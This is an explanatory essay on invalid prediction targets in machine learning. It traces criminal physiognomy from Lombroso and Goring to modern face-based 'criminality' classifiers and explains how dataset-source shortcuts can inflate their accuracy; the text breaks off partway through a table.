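# Screening AI applications for scientifically invalid prediction targets before deployment

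## What makes a prediction target invalid?

A prediction target is the quantity that developers train a machine-learning system to predict, such as tomorrow's value of a share index or whether a borrower will default. A target is invalid if the thing it names does not exist or if the developers' data cannot capture it. Developers can still train a system on an invalid target, and the system will produce scores, often with good reported accuracy. Courts use predictive scores when deciding whom to jail before trial, and hospitals use them when deciding who gets extra care, so an invalid target can lead to wrong decisions about people.

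Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts faces. The developer collects ten thousand photographs, half of them of people with a criminal conviction, and tags each one "criminal" or "non-criminal". The program takes in a picture and outputs one of the two words. When its output differs from the tag, an optimisation procedure slightly changes the program's internal numbers to reduce the average mismatch. After many passes, the program sorts most of the pictures as the developer did. This is supervised learning, where "supervision" means that the examples come with tags. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes it as the prevalent way of building predictors from data.

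Each tag is a label, the recorded value of the target variable for one training example. The target variable is the quantity that a model learns to predict, here whether a person has a conviction. A police force already holds the list of convictions, so it would have little use for that prediction alone. It wants to know about criminality, a standing disposition to commit crimes, which nobody can observe directly. Criminality is a construct, a property that people infer from measurements. Conviction serves as a proxy for it, meaning a recorded quantity that stands in for the property of interest. The procedure that turns a construct into something countable is its operationalisation. For criminality, someone reports an offence, the police arrest a suspect, a court convicts, and a clerk records the result. Some offenders drop out at every step, and some innocent people are convicted.

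Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists often conflate a construct with its operationalisation, and that many of the known harms of automated scoring come from mismatches between the two. For example, a developer who says that a program "detects criminals" is treating the label it predicts as if it were criminality itself.

### Four faults

A prediction target is most plainly invalid when its name doesn't refer to a real property. "Criminal" covers the embezzler, the burglar and the deserter. Legislatures add and abolish offences, and the same act can be a crime in only some jurisdictions. People do differ in how often they break the law, but that difference is in their conduct under a particular legal code. The face-sorting program would work only if all these people shared one inner quality that showed in their features. The belief that character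 shows in the face or body is called physiognomy. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) uses predicting criminality from faces as its example of a task that fails at first inspection, because a large body of research has disproved physiognomy.

A developer might reply that criminality means whatever the labels record. That definition gives the program a target that exists, but the program then predicts only which folder a photograph came from, and the developer can no longer make the claim that made it worth buying. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which includes a rubric for grading how well papers measure social concepts, withholds its top grade from definitions of this type, such as "toxicity is whatever the Perspective API labels as toxic" (the Perspective API is a tool for scoring online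 comments).

Sometimes the property is real but the label measures something else. American health systems use models to pick patients for programmes of extra care, and many of these models use the cost of a patient's care to measure need. But two equally sick patients will have different costs if one of them has less access to doctors. Jacobs and Wallach recount an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues of one such model, in which only 18% of the patients selected were Black, a smaller share than racial disparities in American health would suggest. Offending and being arrested also differ, yet COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

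In other projects the labels are good but the input carries no information about them. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) describes something close to this case. The researchers recorded 67,842 people who had taken a PCR test and trained classifiers to detect infection from their voices. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) However, most participants had taken the test because they had symptoms. When the researchers compared infected and uninfected people of the same age, gender and reported symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.619, and they suspect that part of the remaining signal also comes from something other than the virus. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (Parker Jones,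 Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, 2018) provides a clearer example. It compared scalp curvature in 5,724 head scans with volunteers' answers to questions about their lives, such as how many vehicles their household owned, and found no significant associations.

The last fault is that a target can be measured accurately and still not justify the decision based on it. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at highest risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The death counts were accurate, and the model predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But a second algorithm, run on the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The likely reason,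 according to physicians, was that asthmatics with pneumonia often went straight to intensive care, which saved them. A hospital that used the scores to decide admissions would have given asthmatics lower priority for the treatment that kept them alive. The physicians needed to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care, but the records did not contain that information.

In the pneumonia case, the target is valid but misused. The other faults make the target itself invalid, but only relative to a claim about what the output shows. For example, a program that separates convicts' photographs from other photographs may predict well where a photograph came from, but the target becomes invalid when someone presents the output as a measure of character.

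### What more data can repair

Developers usually respond to a disappointing result by asking for more data, which helps when the errors are random. Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. If a ruler gives a slightly different reading each time, each reading equals the true height plus a small random error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ, and when the errors centre on zero, the average of many readings converges on h. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, men more so. Averaging a million profiles would give a very precise figure that is still too high.

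Hardt and Recht observe that when labels record the wrong thing, more data only makes a model better at reproducing the flawed target, and more diverse data does not help either. Different labels may help. For example, a hospital can replace the cost of care with direct measures of health. Arrests are much harder to replace as a measure of crime, because no register of all offences exists. If the property a target names does not exist, no relabelling will help.

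An uninformative input is harder to identify, because a small or patchy dataset can produce the same weak result. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers tried to use data gathered between a child's birth and age 9 to predict outcomes for the child and family at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. They had nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, but the winning model hardly beat a simple baseline. Hardt and Recht list the sample size and the missing values (about 73% of all entries) among the possible causes, and add that life courses may simply be unpredictable over six years. A larger study could separate these explanations, but if the input is uninformative, the study would only confirm this, and the developer would need a different input.

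Another ten thousand records of the pneumonia hospital's existing practice would still mix the effects of illness and treatment. Coston and colleagues note that developers can estimate what would have happened under a different decision if they have measured every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. That condition is hard to meet. In other cases, it is better to drop the prediction. American courts use models to predict which defendants will miss their court date, and jail those at high risk. Attendance is easy to record accurately, but defendants often miss court because they lack transport or childcare, as Hardt and Recht point out, and a court can help with those problems without jailing anyone.

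### What a held-out score establishes

Before reporting an accuracy figure, a careful developer trains the program on some of the photographs and tests it on the rest, which are called the held-out data. This test guards against a program that has only memorised its training examples, and it is the standard evidence that a model works.

The calculation is short. For n held-out examples, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, the error of a model f is

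R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is a penalty for each mismatch between output and label. Criminality appears nowhere in the formula. Rename the labels "folder A" and "folder B" and the result stays the same to the last decimal place. A number that does not change with the meaning of the labels cannot be evidence about what they mean.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out when a held-out score estimates a model's performance on further cases. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from the same population, and there must be enough of them. Any larger conclusion needs more premises, written as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. For the face-sorting program, the assumptions would have to include that conviction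 tracks criminality and that the two sets of photographs differ in no other respect, and the score supports neither. Even the narrow conclusion about further cases can mislead, because held-out data usually come from the same collection as the training data and share its defects. Coppock and colleagues point out that if symptoms influenced who was recruited into both halves of a study, a classifier that detects symptoms will do well on both.

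The two readings of "accurate" can differ widely. The usual practice follows what Tal calls the "label-matching" conception of accuracy, under which a model is perfectly accurate if and only if it matches every label. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 commit an offence, and that the police arrest 60 of them along with 20 people who did nothing. A model that reproduces the arrest records perfectly scores 100% on its labels, but it misses 140 of the 200 offenders, and a quarter of the people it flags are innocent.

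### Impossible tasks among the failures of AI

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, by Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), is the best-known attempt to place systems with invalid prediction targets among the other ways AI goes wrong. They object to the "functionality assumption", in which critics and vendors debate a product's ethics as though the product worked. They sorted 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 by cause, all involving a failure of the technology itself. The cases came from an incident database that journalists had helped compile. The first category is impossible tasks, which no system could perform however well its developers built it. The others are engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication, chiefly false claims about a product.

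Raji and colleagues divide impossible tasks into two kinds. A task is conceptually impossible when there is "no plausible connection between observable data and the proposed target", as in the notorious example of predicting criminality from appearance. A task is practically impossible when the property is clear enough but the data needed to predict it do not exist. They write that predictive policing is "arguably" in this class because accurate records of when and where crimes occur have never existed and never will. A task can also be practically impossible for some developers but not others. For example, fragmented billing records can prevent developers in the United States from carrying out a medical task that developers elsewhere could manage.

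The division does not exactly match the four faults. "Conceptually impossible" covers both a missing property and an uninformative input, which are worth separating because finding a better input could solve only the second problem. Using cost in place of need is a bad choice of target variable, which Raji and colleagues would count as an engineering failure, and developers can correct it. They also concede that arguments that a task is impossible often rest on philosophical or morally contested ground, which makes them hard to use in practice. A critic may therefore also need evidence of more ordinary failures.

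The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reprinted the taxonomy for general-purpose systems, but it describes impossible tasks as goals beyond a system's capability. This description obscures the difference between tasks that a more capable model may later do easily and tasks that no model will ever do, such as detecting in a face a property that does not exist.

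### Invalidity, bias and error

Invalidity is a different kind of problem from bias, which is the main concern in public argument about automated decisions. In the height example, a ruler that reads a little high one day and a little low the next makes ordinary errors. Heights on dating profiles are biased because people exaggerate them, men more than women. They are still reports of height, though, so anyone with a tape measure can work out the exaggeration and subtract it. Nobody can correct a criminality score this way because there is no true value to compare it with.

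A system can be equally accurate for every group without measuring the property it is supposed to measure. For example, a program might be trained to distinguish convicts from other people by their photographs. If all the convicts' photographs came from a police camera and all the others came from company websites, the program could learn to tell the cameras apart and be equally accurate for women and men and for every ethnic group. The camera would be a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in one dataset but is unrelated to the property the program is supposed to detect.

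Formal fairness tests do not detect an invalid prediction target. One common test requires equal acceptance rates across groups, and another, called separation, requires equal error rates. A score assigned by coin toss would pass both. A third test, sufficiency, requires that a given score correspond to the same frequency of the outcome in every group. Separation and sufficiency both treat the label as the truth, and Hardt and Recht warn that they become meaningless or misleading when the target variable itself is discriminatory. Coston and colleagues therefore treat validity as a prerequisite for fairness. In practice, people often assess fairness without first establishing validity. Raji and colleagues report that audits of AI hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule, under which each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and rarely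 mention whether anyone has validated the tool's predictions. When researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that they could infer criminality from a face, they advertised that their software did so "with no racial bias".

An invalid label can still cause bias, and a gap between groups is sometimes the first visible sign that the label is invalid. In the care programme, the low share of Black patients pointed to the use of cost as a measure of need. Equalising the selection rates would have brought in more Black patients, but the model would still have ranked people within each group by their predicted healthcare costs.

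## What did criminology find when it looked for criminals' faces?

Criminologists measured prisoners' heads and faces for decades before anyone trained a classifier on photographs. Using calipers and prison registers, they collected data on people with convictions, similar to the data used by the developer with the face-sorting program. They hoped to find physical signs of a disposition to crime.

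### Lombroso's born criminal

In 1876 the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso argued in *Criminal Man* that criminals are throwbacks to an earlier stage of human evolution. He called this condition atavism and expected it to leave visible "anomalies" on the skull and face. His follower Enrico Ferri later coined the term "born criminal".

Lombroso began with 66 skulls from anatomical museums and private collections, including his own. He reported the circumference of 65 and judged 39 of them abnormally small. The skull of Villella, a Calabrian thief, had a 34-millimetre-long hollow at its base that reminded him of animal skulls. He then described 832 living prisoners with the help of prison directors and doctors. He wrote that thieves have small, wandering eyes, that habitual murderers have a glassy stare and a large nose, and that nearly all criminals have jug ears, thin beards and broad cheekbones.

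Such counts mean little without the same counts for people who are not criminals. Lombroso did make some comparisons, for example between the weights of prisoners and 1,331 soldiers, but armies turn away small and sickly men. Mary Gibson and Nicole Rafter, who translated long excerpts from all five editions of the book in 2006, judge that Lombroso had control groups from the start but never used them systematically. In a separate survey of how American textbooks present him, Rafter found that they differ on whether he used any at all.

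In the first edition, Lombroso lists the rates of eleven skull abnormalities among criminals, from 92% with a forward-jutting lower face to 9% with an open seam in the forehead bone. The rates add up to 489%, so the average criminal had almost five of these abnormalities. The list has no comparison with law-abiding Italians, and if they also averaged about five, it described ordinary variation in bone.

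Critics soon pointed out that no single anomaly appeared in every born criminal. Lombroso answered that five or more made the "full criminal type", and that even one made an offender potentially dangerous. He explained handsome criminals by saying they were unusually intelligent. In the fourth edition he added a class of "occasional criminals", who might have few anomalies or none, and made epilepsy a cause of crime, including a "hidden epilepsy" without physical symptoms. His estimate of the share of offenders who were born criminals fell from 40% to 35% and later to 33%. After these revisions, it is hard to think of an offender whose body would have been evidence against the theory.

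### Goring's comparison

*Pioneers in Criminology XIV* (Driver, 1957) reports that Charles Goring, a medical officer in English prisons, objected less to Lombroso's findings than to his method, which involved judging many features by eye. To show the danger of this, Goring made one composite picture from 30 imaginative portraits of criminals and another from 30 photographs of real ones. The two looked very different.

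Goring published his study, *The English Convict*, in 1913, after about twelve years of work. He and other prison doctors collected data on 96 traits for each of more than 3,000 convicts, and the statistician Karl Pearson and his laboratory staff helped organise the data. Goring could not observe a tendency to crime directly, so he used prison records as a proxy. He reasoned that if criminality had outward signs, they should be stronger in men who had more convictions and in men who had spent more of the time since their first conviction in prison. The signs should also differ between types of criminal, such as burglars and forgers.

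He measured these associations with correlation coefficients, which are 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Of 37 physical traits, only 6 had a correlation above 0.15 with type of crime. The average over all 37 was 0.107, and chance alone would have given about 0.075. He tested fewer traits, including head circumference and the distance between the eyes, against the degree of criminality and found no relation.

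These comparisons would miss a mark that all convicts shared equally, so Goring also compared convicts with people outside prison, including Oxford and Cambridge students, Scottish schoolboys, London professors, German army recruits and British Royal Engineers. He corrected for age, stature and intelligence. Without the correction for stature, a group of short thieves would seem to have "criminal" small heads because short men tend to have smaller heads. Hair colour, eye colour, nose shape and left-handedness did not separate the groups. The only significant difference was that convicts' heads were slightly smaller around than the Engineers'. Goring concluded in *The English Convict* that "there is no such thing as a physical criminal type", a passage that a psychologist at the Indiana Reformatory quoted in a review of the book.

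Driver lists several objections to the comparison. Some critics said that Goring's corrections had removed real differences. This objection has some force for head size, since small stature might be part of a criminal constitution, but less for left-handedness or eye colour. A more serious objection was that the professors and Engineers came from different parts of society than most prisoners, and that different people had measured them, using different techniques. But such mismatches usually create false differences, and Goring found almost no differences at all. His data are therefore good evidence against a criminal face that an observer could recognise, and weaker evidence against small average differences.

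### What Goring still believed

After grouping men by class and occupation, Goring did find that convicts other than fraudsters were shorter and lighter than the general population. Thieves and burglars, who made up 90% of the convicts, were especially puny. He attributed this partly to inheritance within a criminal class and partly to weak men being easier to catch. If the second explanation is right, stature helps predict which offenders the police arrest but may be unrelated to who offends.

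The largest correlation Goring found was 0.66, between intelligence and criminality, and he called defective intelligence the one vital mental factor in crime. But the prison doctors had graded each convict's intelligence by impression, although Alfred Binet's intelligence test was available. For the general population, Goring relied on a royal commission's survey. His result therefore depended on the kind of judgement by eye that he had criticised in Lombroso, made by doctors who knew they were examining convicts.

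Goring called the underlying tendency the "criminal diathesis". He assumed that everyone had it to some degree and inferred its strength from convictions and imprisonment. Critics replied that he had studied why people go to prison without explaining why they commit crimes. In the terms of the previous section, he had confused a construct with its label. He also found that criminality ran in families, with a correlation of 0.60 between parents and children. He attributed most of this to heredity and proposed regulating the reproduction of people with "feeble-mindedness", epilepsy or insanity.

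Lombroso's supporters were delighted with Goring's book. In *Charles Goring's The English Convict: A Symposium*, Lombroso's daughter, the physician Gina Lombroso-Ferrero (1914), called it the most important recent document in favour of her father's school. She argued that Goring had only replaced the word "abnormal" with "unusual" and had then shown that criminals differ by constitution. She was largely right about Goring's beliefs, but she had much less evidence about the face. She admitted that she could neither confirm nor contradict Goring's failure to find many of her father's physical differences. Instead, she pointed to a table in which 185 of 285 first offenders lacked a "good appearance", but which included no law-abiding men for comparison.

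### Hooton, Sheldon and the Gluecks

Earnest Hooton, a Harvard anthropologist, revived the search on a larger scale. His assistants measured some 20,000 criminals in ten American states, according to *Time* magazine, and he processed the forms with IBM punched cards. In *The American Criminal* (1939), he reported that criminals were physically inferior to civilians. *Examining the "Anthropometric Mill"* (Ward, 2006) discusses Hooton's proposal to end crime by eradicating the "biological criminal".

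The weak point was again the comparison group, which Hooton called his check sample. It included Nashville firemen and Massachusetts militiamen, whose jobs favour strong men. Goring had already warned about this problem, noting that policemen are taller than other citizens because police forces reject short applicants. The Irish-American criminals had smaller chests and shorter noses and ears than the civilians, but they were also five years younger, according to Oddbooks, a website about unusual books. Noses and ears continue to lengthen in adulthood, so age could explain part of the gap.

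The sociologist Robert Merton and the anthropologist Ashley Montagu made a more basic objection in 1940, that Hooton had no independent standard of biological inferiority. When criminals had lower foreheads or narrower jaws than civilians, he counted those traits as inferior because criminals had them. Measuring more prisoners would not have solved this, because a difference in either direction would have confirmed the claim.

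In *Varieties of Delinquent Youth* (1949), the psychologist William Sheldon studied the build of the whole body rather than the face. He rated 200 young men from a Boston hostel for roundness, muscularity and thinness, each on a seven-point scale, and reported that delinquents tended to be muscular. The criminologist Edwin Sutherland objected that Sheldon had scored delinquency by how "disappointing" he found each youth, so the scores did not reliably show who had broken the law.

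The Harvard researchers Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck used a much better design. They paired 500 boys from reformatories with 500 boys without a record of serious delinquency, matching each pair on age, ethnic origin and intelligence, and drew both groups from poor Boston neighbourhoods. In 1956 they reported that about 60% of the delinquents had a predominantly muscular build, compared with 31% of the others. The difference is too large to be chance. It may have arisen because strong boys win fights and so learn to use force, or because courts more readily lock up a boy who looks dangerous.

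The result is still of little use for picking out individuals. Suppose 100 of a city's 1,000 boys are delinquent. At the Gluecks' rates, 60 of the delinquents and 279 of the others would be muscular, so more than four in five muscular boys would not be delinquent. The finding is also about physique, so it doesn't support Lombroso's claims about ears and noses.

### Policy before and after the tests

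Lombroso advised governments without waiting for better evidence. He wanted judges to base sentences on how dangerous the criminal was, with lifelong confinement for born criminals and, in his later editions, death for some. He also campaigned for parole and suspended sentences for offenders he considered less dangerous. His disciples, who included members of parliament, judges and prison directors, took up these milder ideas too.

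In the United States, the belief that criminality is inborn became part of the eugenics movement, which aimed to improve the population through selective breeding. Open Oregon's *Biological Explanations for Crime* describes laws that allowed states to confine and sterilise poor people by force. Indiana passed the first state sterilisation law in 1907, six years before Goring's book, and its targets included "confirmed criminals". The National Library of Medicine also links physiognomy to restrictions on immigration. The eugenicist Harry Laughlin gave Congress counts of immigrants in prisons and asylums as evidence of inherited defects before it limited immigration in 1924. Those counts served as a proxy for an inborn quality, like convictions in the face-sorting program.

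Goring's result did not stop eugenic sterilisation laws, and he proposed a eugenic remedy himself. Oklahoma passed a law in 1935 to sterilise people with three felony convictions. The state tried to apply it to Jack Skinner, who had stolen chickens and committed two armed robberies. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1942 because it covered thieves but exempted embezzlers. The justices saw no basis for thinking that inherited criminal traits would follow that legal distinction, since legislatures decide which acts belong to a category of crime.

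The National Library of Medicine dates the end of Lombroso's influence to the Second World War, about 65 years after his first edition and 30 years after Goring's book. Evidence was only part of the reason, as the Nazi regime's use of eugenics had also made the whole subject repugnant.

Many people outside universities still believe in physiognomy. For *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, Jaeger, Evans and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,624 Dutch people, and 52% agreed at least weakly that faces reveal character. They also review earlier experiments in which believers relied more on a defendant's face in a simulated sentencing task and were more supportive of facial profiling algorithms, which have revived Lombroso's question using photographs instead of skulls.

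### A ratio for aggression

Psychologists have since repeated part of this history with a single measurement, the facial width-to-height ratio. This is the distance between the cheekbones divided by the height of the face, often measured from the upper lip to the brow. In 2008 Justin Carré and Cheryl McCormick reported that men with higher ratios behaved more aggressively in laboratory experiments and in ice hockey games. Hundreds of studies of the ratio and male dominance followed. Many researchers supposed that wide faces had evolved in men to signal fighting ability.

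In *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies* (2017), Michal Kosinski compared the ratios of 137,163 people with their scores on 55 psychological scales, including impulsiveness and the main personality traits. He found no substantial relation with any of them. This makes a broad link between the ratio and personality very unlikely, but it does not rule out an effect on conduct, because people may hide their aggression in a questionnaire.

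A later evaluation in the journal *Evolution and Human Behavior* undercut the evolutionary explanation. If the ratio of facial width to height evolved in men to signal strength, it should be more pronounced in men. Petrova (2026) reports in *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test* that researchers measured nearly 2,000 faces and found no meaningful sex difference in the ratio, although absolute facial width did differ. Earlier studies had often ignored body size, which affects facial proportions, and had measured facial height in different ways. The evaluation did not test whether wide-faced men are in fact aggressive.

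A 2026 study of political leaders nevertheless reported an effect. Political scientist Ross Miller measured photographs of 1,761 leaders from 174 countries who held office between 1947 and 2010, and compared the ratios with a database of military disputes. His paper in *Politics and the Life Sciences* controls for factors including military power, distance from adversaries, democracy, and the leader's age and gender. Leaders with wide faces were about three times as likely to start a conflict in their first year in office as those with narrow faces, according to *The shape of a leader's face might predict their likelihood of starting a war* (Dolan, 2026).

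Miller himself stresses that three times a small probability is still small. If narrow-faced leaders had a 1% chance of starting a conflict in that year, wide-faced leaders would have a 3% chance, and predicting conflict from a wide face would be wrong 97 times in 100. The association may also arise even if face and temperament are unrelated. Dolan mentions research in which people who felt threatened by group conflict preferred leaders who looked dominant. If countries in danger choose such leaders, wide-faced leaders will take office when war is already more likely, and the effect will be largest in their first years. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to compare leaders who came to power under similar threats.

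### What biological criminology still claims

Biology does help explain crime. Rafter points out that Lombroso anticipated some current ideas, including the distinction between people who offend for most of their lives and those who stop after their teens. Researchers make this distinction by following the same people for decades and recording what they do. Other researchers compare twins or adopted children with their relatives. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 such studies in 2002 and attributed about 41% of the variation in antisocial behaviour to genetic differences and the rest to environment.

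These findings describe how conduct varies across a population and do not imply that a person's conduct shows in their face. It would show only if the genes or early experiences that affect offending also shaped facial features, consistently enough for an observer to tell offenders from other people of the same age, class and ancestry. Many people seem to assume this link without noticing. In the Dutch survey, those who thought personality was biologically determined were somewhat more likely to believe in physiognomy, and Jaeger and colleagues suggest that these respondents imagine a common cause of both character and appearance, such as genes.

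### Why the tests came late

At a congress in Paris in 1889, Lombroso proposed a test of his own theory. Supporters and opponents would together examine 100 born criminals, 100 people with criminal tendencies and 100 normal people, and he promised to retract the theory if the groups proved identical. The congress agreed, but nobody did the work. The stated reason was that no one could distinguish the three classes with absolute accuracy. Lombroso-Ferrero calls this a pretext, but the difficulty was real. Lombroso recognised born criminals by their anomalies, so a committee that selected them by his method would have been certain to find anomalies.

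Goring avoided the circular reasoning by sorting people according to their convictions, which anyone could check. He compared convicts with each other and with outsiders, and the results settled the claim about a recognisable criminal face 37 years after Lombroso made it. The study needed statistical methods that Pearson and others developed mostly in the 1890s, and access to thousands of prisoners, which only a government could give. It began only after members of a later congress in Geneva regretted the failure of the Paris plan and Griffiths, an English prison official, went home to start measuring.

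No such obstacle explains the later delays. Hooton could have compared his civilian groups with each other before publishing, to see whether firemen and militiamen differed as much as criminals and civilians did. The Gluecks' matched pairs required patience and money but no new mathematics. Comparing the facial ratio in men and women required only photographs, a fixed definition of facial height and a record of body size. Researchers had all of these in 2008, but most went on to look for new things the ratio might predict.

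## How can a model score 90% on a target that does not exist?

In November 2016 two engineers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, posted a paper that used machine learning to revisit Lombroso's question. Their best classifier separated photographs of criminals from photographs of other men with 89.51% accuracy. They had expected modern tools to refute physiognomy, but took the result as evidence that software can infer criminality from a face. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) later reprinted the paper with a reply in which they concede several of their critics' points. Goring had found almost no difference between the faces of convicts and other people, so a score this high needs an explanation.

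### Where the photographs came from

Wu and Zhang collected portraits of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without beards or scars. A program gathered the portraits of the 1,126 non-criminals from the internet. About half of these men had university degrees, and most of their portraits came from organisations such as law firms and estate agencies, which had taken them for their websites. Of the 730 portraits of criminals, 330 came from police notices about wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement. A wanted suspect may never have stood trial, although Wu and Zhang describe all 730 men as convicted.

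They cropped each picture to the face, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to greyscale and evened out the brightness. They then split the pictures into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Of the four types of classifier they tried, the best was a convolutional neural network, a design suited to images, with an AUC of 0.954.

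In 2020 Hashemi and Hall reported 97% accuracy with a similar network. They later withdrew the paper because they had not sought ethics approval, according to the journal's retraction notice. Their criminal class was 5,000 police mugshots from a collection held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Police take mugshots at arrest, so this class too may include people who were never convicted. The 5,000 non-criminal photographs came from five other collections of faces.

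### How the source gives away the label

*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) lists differences between Hashemi and Hall's two classes that have nothing to do with faces. The mugshots were all PNG files, and the other pictures were all JPGs. NIST had digitised the mugshots from printed photographs with one model of Kodak camera, whereas the other pictures were taken of live people with various cameras. The mugshots were originally greyscale, but Hashemi and Hall had converted the others from colour.

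The network receives only pixel values, but these differences leave traces in the pixels. JPG compression discards fine detail that PNG preserves. Camera sensors add a faint noise pattern that forensic analysts use to identify the camera. Suppose that one such trace appears in all 5,000 mugshots and in none of the other pictures. A rule that checks only for the trace will make no errors on the training data or on the held-out data, which comes from the same two sources. Training changes a network in whatever way reduces its errors, and no facial feature could predict the label more accurately than this trace.

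Hashemi and Hall saw the difficulty, but wrote that the different conditions "might have slightly contributed" to the result. They also checked whether the network was gaining accuracy by recognising women, who appeared in 25% of the non-criminal pictures and only 4% of the mugshots. Accuracy hardly changed when they repeated the experiment with men only, so sex is an unlikely explanation, but the men's mugshots and non-criminal pictures still came from separate sources.

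Neural networks are very good at recognising where a picture came from, even when people would struggle. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, took a million pictures from each of three huge, varied web collections and trained a network to name the collection. It was right 84.7% of the time on new pictures, against 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, still reached 72.4%. In an experiment described in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), a network saw only a 20-by-20-pixel square from the top left corner of each picture in a well-known set of face photographs, and still classified the pictures far better than chance. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers in fields from brain scanning to number-plate recognition now train networks to name a picture's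 source to measure bias in their data.

Wu and Zhang took more precautions than Hashemi and Hall. To show that their classifiers had not memorised the pictures, they gave the same photographs random labels, and average accuracy fell to 48%. They concluded that only an intrinsic difference between the two sets could explain the higher score with the true labels. That is correct, but the difference may lie in the source of the photographs rather than in the men. Random labels also scatter each source's photographs across both classes, so a classifier that recognised the source would fail this test in the same way.

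They also added visible noise to the pictures to mask any camera signature, and the network's accuracy fell from 89.51% to 76.88%. Answering "non-criminal" every time would have scored 60.7%, so the noise removed over two-fifths of the network's advantage over that rule. The drop may come from losing camera traces or real facial detail, since noise hides both. The remaining advantage could still depend on the sitter's pose or expression, which the noise left visible.

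The model may plausibly have detected facial expression. Wu and Zhang found that, on average, the criminals' upper lips curved 23% more and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 20% smaller. In the Calling Bullshit case study *Criminal machine learning*, the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West point out that smiling straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. People often smile in photographs for company websites but seldom in those for identity cards. Bergstrom and West could see only six of the original photographs and some composites, so they could not confirm this explanation. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiles, though not for fainter expressions, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminal composites as more relaxed, not as smiling. But how relaxed a man looks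 may also depend on who photographs him and why.

The two groups of men probably also differed in wealth. Wu and Zhang could not control for this because they had no information about the sitters' wealth, and they expected accuracy to drop if they did. They also called their treatment of court convictions as the truth a "serious oversight". Bergstrom and West mention evidence that juries are more likely to convict unattractive defendants. If Chinese judges share this prejudice, a classifier could predict convictions from faces without being able to tell who commits crimes.

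### A test on presumably innocent faces

Bowyer and colleagues tested how high a classifier could score without learning anything about crime. They took 1,721 frontal faces from the NIST mugshots and the same number from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from the web. They reduced each picture to counts of edge directions in each small patch. They trained a support vector machine, an older and simpler type of classifier that finds a boundary between two classes, on 60% of the pictures. It was 95.86% accurate on the remaining 40%, close to Hashemi and Hall's result.

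Next they gave the same classifier 689 frontal portraits from FERET, a third collection, which they expected to include few or no convicted people. It labelled 63% of them "criminal". A working detector of criminality would have flagged almost nobody. The classifier had learned to separate the first two collections, and it had to assign every new portrait to one of them. FERET portraits are posed, like mugshots, which may be why it labelled most of them "criminal".

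This experiment used a different classifier and different non-criminal photographs, so it cannot show which trace Hashemi and Hall's network relied on. But their 97% accuracy is worthless as evidence, because a much simpler program did nearly as well by telling the photo collections apart.

Human judges can benefit from the same flaw. In an earlier study at Cornell University, volunteers told criminals from non-criminals better than chance in some conditions, but the researchers had mixed mugshots with photographs of students on campus. A later Cornell study took all its photographs from one source, and people's accuracy was low, though still above chance. According to Bowyer and colleagues, its author thought context outside the face probably explained many of the judgements. Faces may still carry a small signal, but not enough for accuracy close to 90%.

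A classifier can separate "criminal" from "innocent" faces even when the people do not exist. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from OpenAI and Google to edit computer-generated faces so that each person looked as if they had a criminal record, or as if they had none. One wording of the request forbade mugshots, and the other asked for a character in a thriller. A classifier trained on the edited pictures told the "criminal" versions from the "innocent" ones with 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the image model and the wording. With the wording that forbade mugshots, the figures were 77% and 86%. As a check, the researchers split pictures made with the same request into two halves, and the classifier could not reliably tell the halves apart. Nobody pictured could have committed a crime, so the classifier must have been detecting the image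 models' stereotypes of criminals.

### One person, five photographs

Bowyer and colleagues argue that an attempt to detect criminality from faces would fail even if the developer photographed everyone with the same camera in the same room, because nobody can say what the correct labels are. They imagine five photographs of one person. In photograph A, the person has never thought of committing a crime. In B, they have planned one and resolved to carry it out, and in C, they have done it. In D, they are in prison, and in E, they have served their sentence and are free. The developer must decide which photographs to label "criminal", and each choice implies a belief about faces.

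| Pictures labelled "criminal" | What the developer must believe |
|---|---|
| A to E | The face shows a criminal nature before the person has thought of any crime |
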